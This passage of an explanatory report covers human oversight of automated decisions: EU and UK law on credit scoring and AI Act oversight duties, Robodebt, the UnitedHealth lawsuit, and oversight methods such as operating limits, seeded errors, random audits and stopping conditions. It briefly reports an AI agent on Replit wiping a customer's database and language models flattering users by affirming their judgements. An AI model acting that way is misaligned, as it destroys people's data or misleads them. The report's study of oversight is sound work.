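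The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains. The court noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that the involvement of bank staff made no difference, because they nearly always followed the score. Without this ruling, both companies might have avoided explaining the result, since SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

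The judgment does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for this to apply. How often staff follow the score is an imperfect guide to how much they rely on it. If a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with poor scores, its staff may be accepting the score without review, or they may be studying each file and finding that the score is usually right. A record of what other information staff had, and whether it ever changed the outcome, would be better evidence.

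### What the person is entitled to know

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes the resulting dispute over what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, clear enough for her to understand which of her personal data had gone into the result and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret cannot simply refuse to give it. It must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests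 on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

The customer needs enough explanation to find a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The law does not require enough detail for her to repeat the calculation.

This works less well for an optimised plan, because one person's result depends on everyone else's data. In the refugee example, Amina's placement depended on Daniel's chances of finding work. A full explanation would have to include those chances, which are his personal data. The court addressed that problem too, and left it to the authority or court to decide how much to disclose. A planner could avoid some of the problem by explaining that City A had one place and that another person would lose more by going elsewhere.

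### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates the arrangements around a system, whereas Article 22 protects the person at the end. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
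- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene or stop it safely.

Nothing on this list requires the overseer to work out the answer again. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The two organisations hold these duties, not Helen personally. If her agency's software were high-risk, she would need to know about the four-hour default, and the agency would find it hard to defend 20 minutes for 900 visits as support.

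Article 14 sets demanding requirements for the powers an overseer must have, but no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A provider can supply an override button and a warning about automation bias, yet experiments have found that reviewers with both still miss errors.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

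| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

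### Does software that only improves performance count?

The AI Act treats some systems as high-risk because they are safety components, for example in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Many optimisation systems work in these sectors, so whether they count as high-risk can depend on how the Act defines a safety component.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendment, largely exempts them. A system is not a safety component if it is used only for aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience that are unrelated to safety. But it does count as one if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

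A district heating company might use software to burn less fuel. The software's purpose is to save money, which suggests that the exemption applies. But if a fault could leave thousands of homes without heat in January, the exception seems to apply. The company could avoid the exception by adding a separate controller that keeps the heat on whatever the software does, because a software failure would then only waste fuel. Google's cooling system has a similar fallback.

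Answering the question therefore requires working out what would happen if the system failed, not just reading the provider's description of its purpose. That work needs engineers familiar with the plant and lawyers who understand the definition.

### Fewer rights when a person takes part

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they provide safeguards. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The person affected has the right to receive information about the decision, to put their case, to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

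These safeguards do not apply if there was meaningful human involvement in the decision. A person whose case an official reviewed therefore has fewer specific rights than one whose case was decided entirely by a computer. That makes sense if the official really considered the case. If the official approved it in a few seconds, the person may get neither a proper human decision nor the protections against an automated one, depending on whether that approval counts as meaningful involvement.

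In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, Huq (2026) argues that older public law can help here. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a newly elected council in England wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, so the education secretary thought the council could not choose the pupils in time and ordered it to adopt the previous council's plan. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, said a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

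Huq applies this duty to officials who rely on AI. An official who gives substantial weight to a recommendation should inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. Officials can do this even if they cannot repeat the calculation. For example, a benefits officer could ask whether anyone had tested the system on claimants with irregular earnings, and what the tests had found.

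One weakness of the duty is that judges usually let the authority decide how much to inquire, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because an official who relies heavily on a system needs information about its reliability to make a rational decision. Huq is proposing how judges should apply the old rule to new technology, so officials cannot yet be sure how much inquiry a court would expect.

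In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that putting a human in the loop does not by itself make that person's involvement meaningful. According to Crick, the committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to form a view that the system has not already shaped.

The committee also found that large AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. It thought responsibility for preventing harm should lie with whoever is best able to prevent it. In Helen's case, the supplier might be responsible for the default window and the director for the 20 minutes.

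The report calls for an AI law, an independent regulator, prior approval for high-risk systems and checks by everyone in the supply chain. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, counts 20 formal recommendations. They have no legal force unless the government and Parliament adopt them.

### Robodebt

An organisation can keep making harmful automated decisions for years even when the calculation is simple enough for anyone to check. Australia's government did so from 2015 to 2019 with Robodebt, its scheme for recovering welfare payments it believed it had overpaid.

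Australians on many benefits report their earnings every two weeks, and higher earnings in a fortnight reduce that fortnight's payment. The tax office had only each person's total earnings over a longer period, often a year. The scheme divided this total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefit. She then returns to her studies, and for the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing and claims a benefit. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while telling the government that she earned nothing.

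For years, officials had used such comparisons mainly as a reason to investigate. They would look at the case and could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the software sent the person a letter. If she did not supply evidence, which might mean payslips from several years earlier, the government could base a debt on the average. The government thus removed most of the human checking and left her to prove the calculation wrong.

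Plenty of people were in a position to stop the scheme:

- Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law.
- Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped.
- The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not get the full picture from the departments.

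In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. Royal commissions are public inquiries that can compel witnesses to give evidence. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding against him.

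The commission's 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, a clear way for people to seek review, publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body to monitor and audit such systems.

The government refunded or cancelled the debts and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, in a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

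Personal consequences came more slowly. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times between them. It could not penalise those who had already left. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the royal commission. After an inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest, it announced in February 2025 that it would investigate them.

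None of this involved a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the formula did not learn. Its arithmetic was correct, but it relied on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Some officials knew before the launch that using this assumption raised a legal problem. If the calculation had been too complex to follow, the lawyers could still have asked what evidence it used to establish a debt, but a tribunal member or a claimant would have found the error much harder to identify.

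### An insurer's prediction

An American lawsuit raises a similar question about whether people or software made the decisions. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, a large health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. UnitedHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital, by comparing the patient with similar past cases. The families allege that the insurer stopped paying when the predicted time was up, even though doctors said the patients needed more care. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps plan care and that its medical staff decide what to cover.

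The lawsuit alleges that more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned. Even if this is right, it is not the tool's error rate, because the complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980. An insurer that hears from so few patients has little chance of discovering its mistakes, but an independent review of a random sample of refusals would show how many there are.

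In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two about the insurance contract to continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told customers that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families say software in effect made them instead. The ruling did not decide whether that is true, but it shows that a company that promises a human decision may have to prove it provided one, even where no AI-specific law applies.

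### Decisions outside these rules

Loan applicants, drivers and welfare claimants can all point to a decision about themselves. Much industrial planning involves no such decision. Reading the EU rules against some typical cases gives roughly this result:

| Decision | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act's high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| A lender refuses a loan because of a score | Applies if the lender relies heavily on the score | Will apply |
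| A platform's software suspends a driver | Applies | Will apply |
| A care agency's software moves a visit | Uncertain, because the effect must be significant | Probably do not apply |
| A school district's software changes bus times | Uncertain, for the same reason | Do not apply, because the education rules cover matters such as admissions and exams |
| A firm closes a depot on its software's advice | Does not normally apply | Do not normally apply |
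| Software saves energy in a cooling plant | Does not apply | Do not apply unless its failure would endanger health and safety |

If Louisville were in Europe, neither law would clearly have given the thousands of families waiting for late buses a right to challenge the plan. When the delivery firm closes its northern depot, the villagers across the river have no right to be told why their parcels now come in the afternoon. That is reasonable for parcels, but harder to justify for a bus that leaves a child at the roadside, which can do more harm than the loss of a €10 phone contract.

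Some optimisation software may not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act, which are not binding, exclude certain systems that only improve or speed up established methods of mathematical optimisation. An organisation that uses such a solver may have no duties under the Act, even if nobody can check the solver's plans.

Ordinary law still applies to these cases. The patient who missed his insulin could sue the agency for negligence. He might also be able to claim from the supplier under a new EU directive on defective products, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. He would not have to prove that the supplier was careless, but he would normally have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The directive covers harm to people, such as injury and damage to their property. It does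 not cover a delivery firm that only loses money on bad routes, so the firm's position depends on its contract with the supplier.

Such a contract is of limited use if nobody recorded who chose the settings. The Louisville bus plan allowed 30 seconds for each stop, half the district's own rough figure. A written record of who approved the 30 seconds, and on what evidence, would have shown who was accountable for that setting, even though it would not have made the buses run on time.

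## How can oversight work when single decisions cannot be reviewed?

Helen had about 1.3 seconds to review each home visit, so her approval could not protect the patient who needed insulin. Someone could have protected him weeks earlier by correcting the four-hour default. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that when people stop supervising an AI agent step by step, the work of checking moves to setting the agent's authority beforehand, keeping evidence while it runs, and validating results and settling disputes afterwards.

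### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose a reviewer at a benefits office can properly examine 40 cases a day, at 12 minutes each, while the office's software decides 4,000. She can examine 1 per cent of them properly, or glance at each for about 7 seconds. Reviewing every case properly would take 100 reviewers.

More accurate software may not reduce the total number of harmful approvals. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop them, while better screening halves its error rate. If the agency used to receive 1,000 applications and wrongly approved 2 per cent, it made 20 harmful approvals. With 3,000 applications and a 1 per cent error rate, it now makes 30. The extra applications may also bring more good products, so the agency has to weigh that benefit against the added harm. Naito is concerned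 with fields where a single failure can be severe.

Hiring more reviewers helps only for a while. If the workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling their number postpones overload by 2.6 years. Growth can also be sudden. In December 2025 Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research showing that patent examiners who get fewer hours for each application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones.

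*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses AI in public services, makes the point that reviewers can use their time better if the right cases reach them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. One possible reason is that the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

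### Agreeing on the objective, and on when to stop

The objective and constraints behind a year of plans may fit on two pages, even though the plans themselves may fill thousands. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that people who cannot judge every change an AI makes to a program can still judge the standing decisions that each change must respect, because these are short, stable and few. In Louisville, a public list of settings would have shown the drivers the setting "30 seconds for each stop".

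Public review can catch a wrong number or a missing constraint. It misses mistakes in how the software applies the list, and effects that no reader foresees. It also takes time, and publishing the rules of a fraud filter would help fraudsters. Some governments have begun to publish such information. A North Carolina executive order signed in September 2025 provides for public review of state agencies' high-risk uses of AI, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026).

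A trial run on past data reveals more, because people can react to a finished plan. A delivery firm might replan last month's rounds and ask its drivers which new routes they could not have driven. The cooling trials with Trane similarly exposed some overly strict constraints. A trial run mainly takes staff time. Past data cannot show how customers will respond to the new plans, or what will happen in conditions the data do not include.

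The organisation should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. It might agree to return to the old routes if more than 3 per cent of parcels are late for three days in a row, and name the manager who gives the order. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a proposal for automating administrative work, recommends writing such conditions into the operating agreement and halting expansion if quality keeps falling, even when the system appears to be handling more cases. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) says organisations should keep a history of every change to a threshold, so that nobody can raise the 3 per cent to 5 after a bad week without a record. These conditions cover only what the organisation measures, and they are useless if it has nothing to go back to, as was the case in Louisville.

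### Operating limits

Operating limits let a system act alone within bounds that an accountable person has set. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes five questions for setting them in software security:

- How bad would a mistake be?
- Can someone undo it, and how fast?
- Is there time for a person to review the action?
- Does an independent check exist?
- Could an attacker manipulate the information the system relies on?

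Ghanem considers the second question the most important. Security software might block a suspicious internet address without approval if the block expires automatically, but it would need approval to change the code that handles logins. In 2025 an AI agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a customer's database. A stored copy, not the agent's instructions, made recovery possible. Replit's remedies included separating the agent's test data from live data and making changes easier to undo.

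Limits can also be stricter for one outcome of a decision than for the other. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns allocating humanitarian aid, lets software queue cases for human review but never reject anyone on its own. A wrong rejection deprives someone of aid, which is worse than wasting a trip on a needless review.

A system can do harm without crossing a limit. If pricing software may raise a price by up to 2 per cent a week, the price can almost triple in a year. The firm therefore needs a limit on the total change as well as on each step. The problem in Louisville was that the limits allowed the 40-minute waits.

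The usual objection to limits is that they sacrifice some of the gain, as happened when Google restricted its cooling system to a narrower range of settings. A firm can estimate this loss by solving the same problem with and without the limit. If capping routes at eight hours adds 1 per cent to total driving time, managers can decide whether the protection justifies the extra driving. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI in running computer services, predicts that organisations will extend a system's authority through many narrow permissions rather than a single broad one. That would let them loosen the limits where the results are good.

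### Starting small, with a way back

*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) sets out four stages for introducing software that permits or blocks the actions of AI agents, and a planning system could follow much the same order:

1. Observe: the software only records what happens.
2. Shadow: it makes decisions that have no effect, and reviewers examine where these differ from existing practice.
3. Selective use: its decisions take effect for a few well-understood kinds of case.
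4. Broad use: the organisation adds further kinds once it understands the differences, the reviewers' workload and how to handle incidents.

The shadow stage can expose wrong decisions before they hurt anyone. But staff still do all the work, so this stage does not show that the system can replace any of it, as *The Last Human Gate* points out. The organisation also pays for both methods at once.

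Selective use shows real results while exposing few people to them. It can miss problems that appear only at full scale, such as delays that build up across hundreds of buses or bidding software that loses its advantage once every advertiser has it. Returning to the old system is harder for a school district than for a cooling plant, but a district can make it easier by keeping the old bus routes ready for a term.

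### Limiting the number of decisions

An organisation can also cap how many decisions the system puts into effect each day. If the benefits software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, a cap that cuts its decisions from 4,000 a day to 400 reduces the wrong ones from 80 to 8. The other 3,600 applicants must wait or go through the old process, which may make more mistakes. A cap therefore makes most sense while the error rate is still unknown.

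Naito's proposal deals with a harder situation, in which outsiders decide how much work arrives. A patent office would fix the total time its examiners spend on review, for example 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work over. Examiners would never have to rush, however many applications came in, but the queue might grow without end. The office must therefore also limit intake, by giving each verified person an allowance and requiring them to spend their own time to submit more. Naito suggests making applicants wait in person instead of charging a fee, because a rich applicant would hardly notice a fee.

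People adapt to limits. After the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. The United States adopted a limit on claims in 2007 and withdrew it two years later after a court challenge. Delay can itself cause harm, so urgent cases need exemptions, and waiting is hardest for people who are disabled or live far away. In Naito's simulations, the design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This figure depends on assumed values, and most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn to get around the scoring of complex applications within about six years.

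### Do the reviewers still notice?

The EDPS recommends checking people who supervise automated decisions in a way similar to how airports check security screeners, who spend hours looking at harmless bags. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether she caught or missed them.

Such seeded errors make it possible to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which ordinary records cannot show because nobody knows how many real errors the reviewer missed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, advise counting false alarms as well, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. By their calculations, 100 flawed cases and 100 clean ones are enough to distinguish reviewers who catch half of the errors from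 reviewers who catch 90 per cent, but too few to detect a slight decline since the last test. If 2 of the benefits reviewer's 40 daily cases are seeded, she needs 50 working days to see 100 seeded errors.

Planted errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. They also take up review time, and someone must make sure that none of them takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. They warn that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, that managers may use the data to judge staff, and that people may learn to pass the test instead of reviewing well.

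*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows where reviewers go wrong when they check programming work by AI agents. The researchers planted silent defects in the work. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, then checking whether the balance was zero. In 35 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect, participants produced evidence that could have revealed it, but having that evidence did not guarantee that they found and fixed the defect. Their oversight improved in a second round.

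Reviewers who normally work with an automated checker should also take the test without it. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. American rules for nuclear reactor operators guard against this loss of practice. To keep an active licence, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. They also take an annual operating test and practise for emergencies.

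A reviewer who never overrides a system known to make errors is a warning sign. Ghanem writes that such a person "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says". If the benefits software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the reviewer has approved 1,000 in a row, she has almost certainly let about 20 errors through. The error rate must come from another source, such as an audit, because fewer overrides may only mean that the software has improved. A normal override rate does not prove that she is paying attention either. If she rejected 20 of the 1,000 cases at random, her override rate would match the error rate, but she would catch fewer than one of the errors on average.

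### What a random audit can reveal

The reviewer could instead spend her day on 40 cases drawn at random from the 4,000. At an error rate of 2 per cent, she would find about one error a day and miss the other 79. This is nearly useless for correcting individual decisions, but it estimates the system's error rate well, because in 25 working days she examines 1,000 of 100,000 cases.

| Question | What her 1,000 cases show |
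|---|---|
| How often is the system wrong? | About 2 per cent of the time, with a margin of roughly 1 point either way |
| Who received a wrong decision? | About 20 of some 2,000 people |
| Is there a fault that affects 1 case in 10,000? | She has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing even one example |
| Is the system worse for a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants? | She sees about 10 of their cases, and even if the error rate for them is 10 per cent, there is a 35 per cent chance that all 10 are correct |

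Even if she found no errors, the error rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent by the 3/n rule, or 12 wrong decisions a day.

Widespread failures are much easier to detect than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes random checks on whether people at AI companies still understand the research their systems produce. If they fail to understand a quarter of it, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 2 per cent, it would take 228 audits to have the same chance.

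The EDPS points out that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and doesn't protect people whose cases aren't picked. It suggests sampling more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure, and covering different groups. Part of the sample must remain purely random so that the organisation can compare one month with the next. The system under audit should not draw the sample. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents had to send about 1 per cent of customer requests to human review at random. Because shared and structured inputs can make the agents' collective choices less random, a separate random-number generator is safer.

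An organisation can make the system's authority to act depend on audit results. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes this for payment fraud. The software may approve or block payments automatically only while recent random audits show that its error rate is below a set limit, after allowing for chance and the age of the evidence. Otherwise, the cases go back to people. Audits count towards the same workload as ordinary reviews, so managers can see how much staff time they take.

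### Appeals, incident records and outside auditors

An appeal can correct a case that sampling would miss, and the person who appeals may have information that the system lacks. But appeals help only people who know they were harmed and have the energy to object. The liver score and the lawsuit against UnitedHealth both illustrate this weakness. Organisations can reduce it by telling everyone affected that software was used in the decision and which facts it used. They should also compare successful appeals with the results of random audits, because a group with many errors and few appeals probably does not know its rights or does not trust the process.

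Correcting one case leaves the fault in place for everyone else. Robodebt, for example, continued for two years after a tribunal member ruled against its method. An incident record can help people see that separate cases share a fault. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, how serious it was, how long it took to discover and what kind of review the work had received. A rise in recorded defects may mean that the system is getting worse or that people are searching harder. Recording defects in randomly selected work, searched with the same effort each time, helps to distinguish the two.

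Outside auditors can examine problems that insiders would rather avoid. The EDPS wants them to study the human reviewers as well as the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, which may mean they exercised little independent judgement.

Auditors need access to more information than a public register may give them. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined a city's public register of algorithms. The documents behind one entry mentioned "legal tests" before the software went into use but did not explain what they were. Staff from an ombudsman's office and civil society groups said the register gave far too little detail to support a court case.

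Auditors may also lack the skill to judge an advanced system. That is a serious problem if their job is to find a better plan than the software did, but much useful auditing doesn't require that skill. Louisville's auditors compared the district's answers with AlphaRoute's settings. An auditor can also draw a random sample, time some bus stops or plant errors. An audit team does need specialists to find faults that only a specialist would recognise, and its client can test them with planted errors too. Even AI companies have little evidence of how well their own staff catch such errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the reviewers.

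### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

The EDPS's 2025 paper rejects 12 common assumptions about people who supervise automated decisions and gives a case against each.

| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
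| Its advice does not influence people's judgement | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a score that was only supposed to support them |
| The supervisor has the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK's 2020 exam algorithm, which gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted |
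| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control before two fatal crashes |
| The supervisor has a practical way to override | Poland's employment advisers lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Supervision can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
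| Supervisors know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a violence risk score |
| Supervisors are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber self-driving car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
| Supervisors intend to prevent harm | Robodebt staff had targets that put the number of debt notices before their accuracy |

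These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, stable working conditions, freedom to override the system without fear, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. For critical decisions it suggests the four-eyes principle, in which a second person checks the first person's decision or judges the case separately. If each catches 80 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 96 per cent. The gain is smaller if the same wrong recommendation has influenced both. Adding a second reviewer also doubles the labour cost.

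The EDPS also wants organisations to collect feedback from the people affected and tell them what changed as a result. It argues that no reviewer can repair a system that is unscientific or violates fundamental rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment. It therefore recommends public evaluation and approval before use, and outright rejection of such systems.

### The people around the reviewer

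Most of these recommendations concern one reviewer and one system. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on the relationships among the professionals who use a system, and on their relationships with its developers and the people it affects. On this view, reviewers develop expertise by talking to colleagues, disagreeing with them and hearing what happened in earlier cases, rather than carrying it from one job to another as a fixed skill.

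A confident answer on a screen may give Helen less reason to ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that agreed with them. Helen might have caught the problem with the insulin visit if she had talked to a nurse every Friday, and the supplier might have changed the default if she had known whom to call. Such contact takes working time, and colleagues can miss the same problems. Banks draws on studies of radiologists, police officers and other professionals, but does not test whether more contact leads to fewer bad decisions.

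### Which measures have been tested?

Several of these measures are already in use: operating limits in cooling plants, planted images at airports, required practice for reactor operators and pilots, and fees for extra patent claims. Appeals and audits are much older than AI. Naito's full design, the audit rule for payment fraud and the stopping conditions in *The Last Human Gate* are proposals. The fact that a measure is in use does not prove that it works. In 2013 America's aviation regulator encouraged airline pilots to fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator could not tell how often they did.

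The central claim is also untested. Ghanem hypothesises that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample of those made within set limits will catch more errors than having a person approve each one. Ghanem says this would be wrong if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as the volume rose.

At the benefits office, a reviewer who glances at all 4,000 cases and catches only 5 per cent of the 80 errors still stops four wrong decisions a day before they take effect. A careful audit of 40 cases finds about one error, after the decision has taken effect. The audit prevents more wrong decisions only if someone uses its findings to correct the system. If auditors find over a month that half of the errors come from one wrong default, correcting it prevents 40 wrong decisions every day.
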